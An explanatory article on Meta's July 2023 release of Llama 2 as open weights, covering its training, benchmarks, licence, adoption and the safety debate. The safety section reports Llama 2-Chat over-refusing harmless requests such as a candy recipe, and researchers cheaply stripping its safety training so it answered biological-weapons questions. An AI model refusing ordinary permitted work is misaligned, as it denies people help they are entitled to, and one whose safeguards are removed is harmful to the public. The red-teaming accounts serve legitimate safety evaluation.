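# Meta's release of Llama 2 as open weights for commercial use (July 2023)

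## What Meta released, and how close it was to the best models of 2023

Llama 2 is a family of large language models that Meta released on 18 July 2023. It came in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each size had a base model, trained only to predict the next piece of text, and a chat model, Llama 2-Chat, trained further to answer users. Meta offered both free for research and commercial use, under a licence with some conditions, and named Microsoft its preferred partner for distribution (Meta, 2023). Microsoft added all three sizes to the catalogue of Azure, its cloud service, where customers could run or adapt them, and promised to optimise them for Windows PCs. Meta had trained the models on its own machines, and other providers also offered them.

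Meta released Llama 2's weights, the long list of numbers that makes up most of a language model. Training adjusts these numbers, also called parameters, and a fairly short program uses them to predict what comes next in a text. People who use ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI launched in November 2022, send their text to OpenAI's servers and never receive the model's weights. Anyone with the Llama 2 files could run the model on their own hardware and change it by training it further. A model that people can download in this way is called "open weights", whatever its licence permits and whether or not the developer has published the training data.

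In February 2023 Meta announced the first LLaMA, in four sizes up to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, for non-commercial work. On 3 March somebody uploaded the files as a torrent, and copies spread after a link appeared on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, and later to the code-sharing site GitHub, and both complied. By the time Llama 2 came out in July, Meta had counted more than 100,000 requests for access to the first model, and people it had not approved had been running the weights for four months. The new release added permission to do so, better models, and a chat version that was ready to use.

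Short descriptions of the release tend to claim all at once that Llama 2 was open, commercial, the first of its kind and "frontier-class", meaning at or near the best general capability available at the time. Test scores can settle the last claim, but understanding them requires knowing something about what Meta built.

### Pretraining

Nearly all the computing went into the base models. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Llama 2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 of them. In pretraining, the model takes a stretch of text and assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's technical paper on the models, reports that Meta repeated this over 2 trillion tokens,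 about 40% more than it used for the largest first-generation models. The paper describes the text only as a new mix of publicly available data, nearly 90% of it English. Meta left out data from its own products and drew more heavily on the sources it considered most factual. The models' prediction error was still falling when training stopped, so stopping at 2 trillion tokens was a decision about cost.

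Meta also doubled the context, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, from 2,048 tokens to 4,096, or roughly 3,000 English words. A longer context takes more memory, because the model stores intermediate results for every earlier token as it writes. To save memory, the 70-billion-parameter model (70B) uses grouped-query attention, in which several parts of the network share those stored results. In trials on a 30B model, this design performed about as well as the ordinary one. The architecture is otherwise close to that of the first LLaMA.

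The amount of computing follows from the sizes. For each token, a model of this type performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to make its prediction, and training needs about four more per parameter to work out how the weights should change. For the 70B model that gives

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) = 8.4 \times 10^{23} \text{ operations.}$$

Touvron and colleagues report that the run took 1,720,320 hours on A100s, the NVIDIA chips that Meta used. An A100 can in theory perform 312 trillion operations a second, so the chips could have performed about $1.93 \times 10^{24}$ operations in that time, and they did useful work at roughly 43% of that peak. This is plausible because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time moving data and waiting for one another. The run would take about 36 days on 2,000 chips. Pretraining all the models took 3.3 million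 chip-hours, including a 34B model that Meta described in the paper but did not release because it had not had time to test the model's safety sufficiently.

Running the finished model is far cheaper than training it, and the main obstacle is memory. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the 70B weights take up about 140 GB, more than a single 80 GB A100 can hold. Rounding each weight to 4 bits reduces quality somewhat but shrinks the file to about 35 GB, which fits on one A100. The 7B model takes 14 GB at 16 bits and 3.5 GB at 4 bits, and the 4-bit version is small enough for an ordinary laptop. The model also needs some memory for the text it is processing.

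### From base model to chat model

A base model continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because both follow questions on the web. Touvron and colleagues spent several months turning the base model into one that answers reliably, and their paper describes the procedure in more detail than developers of commercial chatbots usually gave.

Meta began with 27,540 examples of good behaviour, each a prompt with an answer, mostly written by paid annotators. The model trained on these by predicting the next token, as before, but only the tokens of the answer counted. The team set aside millions of examples from other collections after finding that fewer, better ones gave better results. When they compared 180 human-written answers with the model's own, the model's were often just as good. Paying people to write more answers then seemed poor value, so the team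 focused on having people judge answers instead.

That is the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model to give the answers people prefer. An annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers from different variants of the model, picked the better one, and marked whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or about the same. Meta collected 1,418,091 of these comparisons in 14 weekly batches, the first with 5,561 and the last with almost 250,000. Each batch used answers from the latest versions of the chat model, because its answers changed as it improved, and a reward model (the model that scores answers) soon becomes unreliable on new answers if it is trained only on old ones.

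The judge in question is a reward model: a copy of the chat model with its last layer replaced, so that it returns a single score for an answer where the original would return a next token. Meta trained two, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two goals can pull apart. Clear instructions for making a bomb are helpful to the person who asked for them. Both reward models learned from pairs of answers by minimising the same kind of loss,

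$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(r_c - r_r - m\right),$$

where $r_c$ is the score of the answer the annotator chose, $r_r$ the score of the rejected one, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The margin $m$ depends on how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen answer. Suppose the chosen answer scores 1 point higher. Without a margin the loss is $-\log \sigma(1)$, or 0.31. With a margin of 1 it is $-\log \sigma(0)$, or 0.69, exactly what a reward model with no opinion would incur if there were no margin. Training therefore goes on pushing the scores of clearly unequal answers apart, well past the point at which it would otherwise have eased off.

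The margin improved the reward model only slightly. On fresh helpfulness comparisons, it raised the share of pairs that the model ordered correctly from 62.5% to about 63%, with most of the gain on pairs where one answer was significantly better. The final helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 63.2% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, scored 58.6% on the same task without special training for it. Many of the pairs were nearly equal, which made agreement harder. Where annotators saw a significant difference, the final model agreed with them 80.7% of the time.

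With the reward models in place, Meta improved the chat model in five rounds. The first four used rejection sampling, in which the 70B model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and the chat model trained on the highest-scoring answer as if a person had written it. The smaller models also trained on the 70B model's best answers and gained some of its ability. In the third round, the model got worse at writing rhyming poems. The team had been training each version only on answers from the version just before it, and adding the best answers from all earlier rounds dealt with the problem.

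In the last round they added proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. Here the model writes one answer at a time, receives a reward, and changes its weights at once before writing the next batch. The reward was

$$R = \tilde{R}_c - \beta \, D_{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0\right).$$

The first term is a rescaled score from one of the two reward models. It was the safety score if the prompt had a risk tag or the answer's safety score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. The second term subtracts a penalty proportional to how far the probabilities of the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, have drifted from those of the model at the start of the stage, $\pi_0$. Without this penalty, the chat model could learn to produce strange text that scores well with the reward model but that no person would like. For the 70B model, each step took about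 five and a half minutes and a run had between 200 and 400 steps, so PPO took a day or two.

Meta also improved how well the model followed instructions over long conversations. When early versions were told at the start to play a character or follow a rule, they still followed the instruction in only 10% of tests by the fourth turn, and in none by the sixth. Meta generated dialogues with the instruction repeated at every turn, removed the repetitions, and trained the model on the result. The model then followed its instruction in every test, up to 20 turns.

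### Was it frontier-class?

In July 2023 the most capable model was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led a composite index of model capability until February 2024, several times longer than any model has since. Llama 2 compares poorly with GPT-4 in the results that Meta's own engineers published. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests that were standard in 2023: MMLU, multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects; GSM8K, school math word problems; and HumanEval, short programming tasks checked by running the code.

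| Test | First LLaMA 65B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.4 | 68.9 | 70.0 | 86.4 |
| GSM8K | 50.9 | 56.8 | 57.1 | 92.0 |
| HumanEval | 23.7 | 29.9 | 48.1 | 67.0 |

On general knowledge and school mathematics, Llama 2 70B came within about a point of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous generation and the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. On code it fell far short. Its HumanEval score corresponds to 49 of 164 problems solved, compared with 79 for GPT-3.5 and 110 for GPT-4. Llama 2 got more than twice as many MMLU questions wrong as GPT-4, and over five times as many of the mathematics problems. Touvron and colleagues wrote of "a large gap" to GPT-4 and to the largest version of PaLM 2, Google's model of that spring. The OpenAI figures come from OpenAI's own report, so the test conditions may have differed somewhat, but hardly enough to explain gaps this large.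 The smaller Llama 2 models, which far more people had the hardware to run, were weaker still, with MMLU scores of 54.8% for the 13B and 45.3% for the 7B.

These scores are for the base model, but the case for Llama 2 as a rival to the commercial chatbots rested more on the chat version. Meta had people compare its answers with those of several other models on about 4,000 prompts, with three raters judging each pair of answers. The 70B chat model came close to a draw with ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version), winning 36% of the time, tying 31.5% and losing 32.5%. The raters agreed with one another less on this comparison than on those with a clear winner, as one would expect when two models are similar.

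The significance of the draw depends on the prompts, which covered factual questions, writing, language help, recommendations and conversation. According to the paper, none involved coding or reasoning, although one of its published examples is a percentage problem about jelly beans. The comparison therefore left out coding, where the benchmarks had put Llama 2 furthest behind. The result also depended on the set-up. Meta had given ChatGPT the same opening instructions as its own model, asking for helpful, safe and honest answers; when it removed them, Llama 2-Chat's share of wins rose to 44%. On factual questions, raters sometimes preferred Llama 2's style when both answers were correct, so its lead there doesn't show that it was more accurate. In a separate test with GPT-4 as the judge, the newest Llama 2-Chat had a win rate above 60% over ChatGPT, compared with about 53% from the human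 raters when ties are excluded. The paper's abstract says that the chat models "may be a suitable substitute for closed-source models", which was fair for everyday conversation if the comparison is with the ChatGPT of early 2023. The human raters did not test GPT-4, so their results don't show how Llama 2-Chat compared with it.

Benchmarks from 2023 are too easy to separate the models of 2026, so it is hard to use them to measure how far the field has moved. The research group Epoch AI addresses this by fitting the results of many old and new tests to a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The zero point is arbitrary and scores shift a little as new data come in, but a gap of 10 points is meant to represent the same difference in capability anywhere on the scale. In early December 2026, Epoch AI's *Llama 2-70B* page gave the model 106, level with the GPT-3.5 Turbo of June 2023 and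 four points above the first LLaMA. Claude 2, which Anthropic had released a week before Llama 2, scored 117, and the original GPT-4 scored 122. OpenAI's June update of GPT-4 scored 120, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Jun 2023)* page. Of the 19 models that Epoch AI tracks up to Llama 2's release date, only these three scored higher than Llama 2.

The score of 106 could be slightly wrong for two reasons. Epoch AI lists an MMLU result of 60% for Llama 2 70B, well below Meta's figure of 68.9% and even below the first LLaMA's result, which would tend to lower the score. Epoch AI also notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the score is too high and the true gap to closed models is wider than the index shows. Neither effect is likely to close the 16-point gap to GPT-4.

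By late 2026 both models ranked far down the index. The best score was 173, which was 67 points above Llama 2 70B and 51 above the original GPT-4. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models. Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the 16-point gap between Llama 2 and GPT-4 equals a little over a year of progress. Neither model had the newer reasoning training, and Epoch AI puts progress for models without it at 6 points a year. At that slower rate, the gap equals more than two and a half years.

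Llama 2 was therefore not "frontier-class", and Meta's own paper already showed the gap. But Llama 2 70B was the most capable model on Epoch AI's list that a company could download in July 2023, because OpenAI and Anthropic had not released the weights of the three models ahead of it. It was about level with GPT-3.5, though weaker at code, and well behind GPT-4.

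## What the licence allowed, whether it was a first, and who used the models

Companies could download Llama 2's weights in July 2023, subject to conditions on their use. The term "open weights" refers only to this access. Meta's licence also allowed free commercial use for most companies, but not all. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of "open source", reserves that term for licences that let anyone use, study, change and share a work for any purpose. Meta called Llama 2 open source in its launch announcement, and the OSI objected within days.

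### The licence, clause by clause

To download the weights from Meta's pages on Hugging Face, users had to give Meta their contact details and accept the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*. Using the files or passing them on also counted as acceptance, so the terms bound even someone who used a colleague's copy.

Licensees could use, copy, modify and redistribute Llama 2 anywhere in the world without paying royalties, and a developer who fine-tuned the models owned the modifications. Anyone who passed on the models, or a model derived from them, had to include a copy of the agreement. Meta gave no warranty. A licensee lost the licence by suing Meta or anyone else over a claim that Llama 2 or its output infringed the licensee's intellectual property. Meta could also end the licence of anyone who broke its terms, and that licensee then had to delete the models.

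One of those terms was the Acceptable Use Policy, which banned a list of uses. Many were already illegal, such as fraud, human trafficking and malware, but the policy also banned lawful work, including military applications and the operation of critical infrastructure, transport technology and heavy machinery. Licensees could not pass off the model's output as human writing, and they had to tell their users about any known dangers of the systems they built.

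Another clause barred licensees from using Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model. A company could use Llama 2 to answer its customers and train Llama 2 further on the best answers, but it could not use those answers to train a separate model of its own. Developers had already shown that training one model on another's output worked well. The survey *Large Language Models* (2024) describes Alpaca, a version of the smallest first-generation LLaMA that was trained to follow instructions using 52,000 examples generated by one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models.

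The best-known clause required a company to get a separate licence from Meta if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the release. A start-up with 50,000 users that wanted to sell a writing assistant could therefore use the models for free and without asking permission, provided it followed the other terms.

A company with more than 700 million monthly users in June 2023 had no rights under the licence unless Meta granted them, which it could refuse to do at its sole discretion. Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, named some likely cases. Snapchat had reached 750 million monthly users earlier that year, one forecast put TikTok at 834 million for 2023, and WeChat had passed 700 million in 2016. Affiliates' users counted towards the limit, so a small subsidiary of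 one of these companies also needed Meta's permission. The subsidiary could still buy a finished product containing Llama 2, since the limit did not apply to those who received the model as part of a product.

The clause's 700 million threshold applied only to a company's users in June 2023, whenever the company took up the licence. A company with 300 million users that month and 900 million two years later could keep using Llama 2 without asking Meta, and one founded in 2024 had no June 2023 users to count. The wording is less clear about a start-up that an excluded company bought later, because "affiliates" could mean the company's affiliates in 2023 or its current ones.

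Rajesh Kandaswamy, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Robison that the clause looked like a way to stop Meta's large competitors from benefiting from its work. But Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Hugging Face, pointed out in the same article that ChatGPT had only recently reached 100 million monthly users. With that many users, OpenAI could have built products on Llama 2 for free, though it could not have trained its GPT models on the output. The output clause probably constrained more people than the user limit did, since many developers were training language models and few companies had 700 million users.

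### The dispute over "open source"

In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative welcomed the release for lowering barriers to powerful AI but asked Meta to correct its description of the release as open source. It said the licence broke two points of its definition of open source. Point 5 forbids discrimination against persons or groups, and the user limit treated some companies differently from others. Point 6 forbids restrictions on fields of endeavour, and the use policy listed such restrictions.

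The OSI rejects such restrictions because nobody can foresee every use of a technology. The Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system, ended up in medical devices, aeroplanes and rockets, and its licence did not restrict those uses. Meta's policy barred uses involving critical infrastructure and controlled substances, areas where a language model might do a lot of good. A hospital pharmacy could reasonably wonder whether the policy allowed its stock-keeping software. Meta listed controlled substances under activities that risk death or bodily harm, so the ban may have covered only dangerous uses, but a cautious lawyer would have wanted Meta to confirm this. The OSI objects that developers using open source should not have to ask.

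Robison, however, reported that many people in the field thought licence restrictions could help prevent misuse of AI. Lambert called Llama 2 "not a fully open source system" but a far more open release of a state-of-the-art model than the field had seen in recent years. He and the OSI could both be right, because he compared Llama 2 with closed models, while the OSI compared its licence with a written standard. By that standard, the OSI had the stronger argument. It did not dispute Meta's right to limit competitors' use.

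Meta declined to comment to Robison on the user limit and kept calling its models open source. When the OSI published a separate definition for AI in October 2024, a Meta spokesperson told The Verge that older definitions did not capture the complexity of modern AI models. That may be true of training data, which has no exact counterpart in ordinary software. But it does not address the OSI's first objection, which was about who could use the models and for what.

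Meta also did not publish the training data. Outsiders could run and alter Llama 2, but they could not check what it had learned from or retrain it from scratch. Under the OSI's definition of open source AI, developers must provide enough detail about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Meta loosened some terms in later licences and tightened others. From Llama 3.1, in July 2024, developers could use the output to improve other models, but had to put "Llama" at the start of the name of any such model they distributed. Meta kept the 700-million limit and tied the count to each new version's release date. The Open Source Initiative, in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, complained that newer licences also excluded people in the European Union. That exclusion began with Llama 3.2 and applied to its multimodal models, which take images as well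 as text.

### Was it a first?

Meta did not present Llama 2 as the first of its kind. It noted in its announcement that developers had already released "dozens of large language models". At least three large ones were licensed for commercial use.

| Model | Developer | Release | Largest size | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | BigScience, a research collaboration | July 2022 | 176B | Free, with a list of barred uses |
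| First LLaMA | Meta | February 2023 | 65B | Not allowed |
| Falcon-40B | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | May 2023 | 40B | Free (Apache 2.0) |
| MPT-30B | MosaicML, a US start-up | June 2023 | 30B | Free (Apache 2.0) |
| Llama 2 | Meta | July 2023 | 70B | Free up to 700 million users, with a list of barred uses |

Falcon-40B and MPT-30B came under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that the OSI accepts as open source. It sets no limit on a user's size or purpose, so their terms were freer than Llama 2's. Falcon's developers at first asked for a 10% royalty once a company's revenue from the model passed $1 million, but dropped the demand within about a week. BLOOM's licence barred certain uses, as Llama 2's did, but set no limit on how many users a company could have.

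Before Llama 2, other open-weight releases that allowed commercial use had already included models trained to follow instructions. Falcon-40B had an "instruct" version under the same Apache licence as its base model. MosaicML also offered an instruct model for commercial use, but restricted its chat model to non-commercial use.

Llama 2 stood out for its quality. Touvron and colleagues reported MMLU test scores of 68.9% for Llama 2 70B, 55.4% for Falcon-40B and 46.9% for MPT-30B. They argued that no earlier public release, including BLOOM and Falcon, could substitute for a product like ChatGPT. Llama 2 can be called the first model near the level of GPT-3.5, at least outside coding, that most companies could download, modify and use in commercial products for free.

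Even this lead was brief among the smaller models. In September 2023 the French start-up Mistral AI released Mistral 7B under Apache 2.0. According to *Large Language Models*, Mistral 7B outperformed Llama 2 13B on every benchmark its developers tried, with about half the parameters.

### Who used it

Besides Microsoft's Azure, companies could get Llama 2 from the first day through Amazon Web Services and Hugging Face, which many of them already used. Robison lists Spotify, LG and Qualcomm among the partners Meta named at launch. Being named is weak evidence that these companies used the model, and it shows little about what they later built.

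Developers adopted Llama 2 quickly. *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), a survey of language models, cites a study of early adopters who had adapted it for medical use and for chatbots within ten days. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, built Stable Beluga 2 on the 70B model. Coding was Llama 2's weakest point, and Meta tried to fix it by training the model on another 500 billion tokens of code. Meta released the result as Code Llama in August 2023, including a 34B version, the size it had held back in July.

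Download counts are the closest available measure of total use. The most useful come from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), an independent study of about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. By 23 May 2026, the 7B base model had 31.2 million downloads, the 13B chat model 15.5 million and the 70B chat model 4.9 million. These are the three Llama 2 models that made the top ten for their size, with 51.6 million downloads between them. That is roughly a tenth of the 476 million downloads the whole Llama family had by March 2026. One later model, the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B, had 152.4 million alone. Download figures for the whole family therefore mostly reflect the later generations.

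The family total also starts in November 2023, so it misses Llama 2's first three months. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), another independent study, uses Hugging Face's complete download history, which goes back to June 2020.

Meta reported a much higher figure, announcing in March 2025 that Llama had passed a billion downloads. Lambert and Brand's count for all American models combined stood at 177 million at the start of that month. They count only Hugging Face downloads of the models on their list, and they filter out abnormal spikes in the older data. Meta must have counted far more broadly, so the two totals are not comparable.

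Neither number is a count of users. Hugging Face records a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files. A software team that tests its code automatically may download the same model hundreds of times a week. Small models suit such tests, which helps explain why models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. Conversely, a company may download a model once and serve it to millions of customers, and people who used Llama 2 through a cloud service may not appear in the count. The figures are better for comparing models of similar size than for estimating how many people used any of them.

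Lambert and Brand also count derivatives, the adapted models that developers upload to Hugging Face, which show more directly what people chose to build on. In November 2023, when Llama 2 was Meta's latest generation, 25% of new derivatives were built on Meta's models. That share peaked at 44% in August 2024, after the release of Llama 3.1, and fell to 11% by February 2026. The share built on Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

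### Meta's retreat and partial return

The last Llama models, Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, came out in April 2025. Meta announced a much larger one, Behemoth, and never released it. In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In 2023 Meta had argued that openness made AI safer, because many outside developers could test the models and find problems quickly.

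Meta's next flagship, Muse Spark, was closed. Meta presented it on 8 April 2026 in *Introducing Muse Spark*, and the newsletter article *Life After Llama* called it a pivot away from the open-weights strategy. But in August Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open 30B model small enough for a personal computer with one graphics card. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) describes it as the company's first open release in more than a year. Its Apache 2.0 licence (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026) lets companies of any size use it for any purpose, which Llama 2's licence never did. Zuckerberg now gave competition with China as his reason for releasing open models. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), he called on the United States to rethink its policies if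 it wanted its companies to lead in open-weight models.

Zuckerberg had promised more releases soon, and Meta published the flagship model's weights on 15 October. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the model as version 1.2. It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes "limited commercial terms", and its title accurately calls the model "open-weight", whereas the 2023 announcement used "open source".

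Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that Meta again bars military and critical infrastructure uses, and again charges nothing to developers who adapt the model or build it into their own software. Under the new commercial limit, a company needs a separate agreement if it sells access to the model as a hosted service and has had more than $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months. This covers far smaller companies than the old clause did, and a business can become subject to it as it grows. Meta still keeps its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary, according to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

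### The Chinese lead

While Meta hesitated, Chinese companies took the lead in open models, a field Llama 2 had helped to create. In Lambert and Brand's data, Chinese open models passed American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they led by 1.15 billion to 723 million. Qwen alone had 942 million, nearly twice as many as all Llama models combined. Download counts could exaggerate the lead, because Qwen includes many very small models, but other measures also put Chinese models ahead. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, Chinese models handled 72.7% of the text that the leading open models processed in January 2026. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese models made up 60.5% of open-weight choices in scientific papers that used a single model family.

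Muse Spark Open has not clearly closed the gap in quality. Riley reports that in Meta's own tests, three Chinese models beat it on a coding benchmark, where Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 85 and Muse Spark Open scored 76.4. It beat all three on a test of using software tools.

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies that run Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China had been investigating since April, and received documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on US servers to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. It also reports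 that DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, at a cost of at least $5,000 each in computing and operations, and estimated that replacing one of them would take six months.

Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers anything, so spending figures can badly understate how widely companies use such models. The evidence from the three companies is specific and comes largely from their own records, but it is weaker support for the chairmen's claim about the whole economy. The chairmen acknowledge that much of the use is hard to track.

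They found that companies chose Chinese models for their price, near-frontier performance and ease of customisation, and that no American open-weight model matched them on price and performance. They also warned that free access might not last, because some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, much as Meta's did in 2023. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises their 12 recommendations, which include an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

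## Whether releasing the weights was safe

Meta argued that letting people download and alter Llama 2 made AI safer, while its critics argued that it made AI more dangerous. The two sides agreed on more than their public statements suggest. They differed mainly on the factual question of how much a model of Llama 2's ability would help someone who meant harm.

### Meta's argument and its testing

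In its launch announcement, Meta defended the release by claiming that outsiders would find the models' faults and the community would fix them quickly. If so, an open model should end up safer than one that only its maker can examine. Zuckerberg (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum*, compared this to open-source software, which he said is generally accepted as more secure because more people scrutinise it.

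Zuckerberg also argued that access to the best AI would increasingly determine who had opportunities, so open models would help small companies compete with large ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, estimate that renting the chips to train the Llama 2 family would have cost about $6 million at early-2024 prices, which a start-up using the finished weights did not have to spend. They think open models are unlikely to reduce the dominance of the few companies that supply chips and computing. They also see a benefit in letting users decide what a model should and should not do, a freedom that worried critics.

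Meta had more than 350 people, including employees, contractors and outside specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and election fraud, spend months trying to draw harmful answers from the chat models, a practice known as red-teaming. The developers trained later versions on what the testers found. Touvron and colleagues report that successful attacks on the 7B model fell from an average of 1.8 per tester per hour to 0.45, and that each new version resisted, on average, 90% of the attacks that had worked before. Meta lacked time to finish this testing on the 34B model.

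A rate of 0.45 failures per person per hour is low, but anyone can download the model, and a thousand equally skilled people would still find about 450 failures in an hour. The testers also checked whether the models could help people make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Touvron and colleagues call the findings "marginal" and write that Meta mitigated them. The tests covered the chat models as Meta had trained them, so they could not show what the models might do after someone else retrained them.

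To compare the safety of its models with others, Meta collected about 2,000 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, roughly a third of them spread over several turns of conversation. Three raters scored each answer on a five-point scale, and a majority decided whether it broke Meta's safety rules. Llama 2-Chat broke them about as often as ChatGPT or less often, and less often than most of the open models. Falcon also had a low rate, partly because its answers were short and not very helpful. But Meta wrote the rules, trained Llama 2-Chat to follow them and judged every model by them. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that these standards probably favoured Llama 2-Chat, so the ranking is weak evidence that it was safer than ChatGPT. There is better evidence that it was much safer than Meta's own earlier versions.

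Safety training made Llama 2-Chat sometimes refuse harmless requests because they contained a word such as "bomb". It refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts in this way, but a much larger share of 210 prompts that Meta had written to sound dangerous without being so, including a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. Touvron and colleagues concede that the tuning sometimes "goes too far".

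Meta also released the base models, which had no safety training. On ToxiGen, a test of how often a model writes hateful text about social groups, the 70B base model produced toxic text 24.6% of the time and the 70B chat model 0.01%. The base model's rate was slightly higher than that of the largest first-generation LLaMA, which may be because Meta chose not to filter the training text aggressively. Heavy filtering can make a model worse at useful tasks, such as detecting hate speech, and can accidentally remove text about some groups. Touvron and colleagues therefore told developers to add their own safeguards before using a base model, but nothing obliged developers to do so.

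### The critics' argument

The case against release has four steps:

1. Nobody can recall weights after their release, and the developer cannot monitor what people do with them.
2. Users can remove the safety training.
3. The altered model gives real help to someone who wants to cause serious harm.
4. Release therefore adds to the risk of serious harm.

Few people disputed that releasing the weights was irreversible. Kapoor and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to open models, list this among the properties that distinguish open models from closed ones. Meta cannot monitor how people use Llama 2 on their own computers or cut off their access, as OpenAI can with ChatGPT. Meta's licence banned many harmful uses, but criminals could ignore it.

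Outside researchers showed in 2023 that they could cheaply remove the safety training from Llama 2-Chat, so that training did not settle whether the release was safe. Running the modified model is also cheap. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of a 750-word prompt to the 70B model at between 0.2 and 6 cents.

Meta's claim that the community fixes the faults it finds is also weaker because nobody can recall the weights. Meta can correct the next version, but copies of the old one stay as they were. Seger and colleagues explain why fixing a language model is different from patching ordinary software. A software patch usually fixes the flaw completely, often installs itself, and protects the person who installs it. A safety fix for a language model is seldom complete, and it usually removes an ability, so anyone who wants that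 ability has a reason to keep the old copy. Meta's claim therefore holds for well-meaning developers who keep their models up to date, but not for the people the critics were worried about.

Outsiders did find faults, as Meta had predicted. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used open models, including Llama 2, to discover a kind of attack that also worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Both sides could use this example, because the discovery gave every developer a chance to strengthen its defences but also meant that one company's release had exposed weaknesses in its competitors' closed models. The developers of those closed models could at least change their systems for all users at once.

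Seger and colleagues proposed that developers could get the same scrutiny with less risk by giving vetted auditors special access, releasing models in stages, or paying people who report safety problems. These measures only partly substitute for releasing the weights. Kapoor and colleagues point out that some research, including work on how models function internally, needs the weights themselves, and that closed developers regularly retire old models, after which nobody can repeat experiments on them.

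It was much harder to settle whether the altered model gave people real help in causing serious harm. Seger and colleagues conceded that the AI of 2023 had arguably not yet crossed the threshold for the most extreme risks, but argued that some later models would be too dangerous to release, at least at first.

### The public dispute in 2023

The dispute began before Llama 2. In a letter dated 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Zuckerberg about the spread of the first LLaMA (U.S. Senate, 2023). They granted that open models help research and competition, but complained that Meta seemed to have made no meaningful assessment of the risks. In their example, LLaMA complied with a request to write a note pretending to be someone's son and asking for money, while ChatGPT refused. They also asked whether Meta had a policy on when a model should not be public. Meta released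 Llama 2 six weeks later, this time with a long account of its safety testing.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended the release on BBC radio the next day. He said warnings of existential threats mostly concerned models that did not exist (Taylor, 2023, *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. … ‘quite stupid’*). Wendy Hall, co-chair of a British government review of AI, had compared the release to handing out a template for a nuclear bomb. Clegg called this "complete hyperbole" and said developers were already releasing open models all the time (The Irish Times, 2023, *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’*).

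Zuckerberg and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology both attended a closed Senate forum on AI on 13 September. Harris told attendees that his team had cheaply removed Llama 2's safety controls and that the model then answered questions about biological weapons, according to a Washington Post report republished by the Press Herald. Two people familiar with the meeting said Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find such information on the internet.

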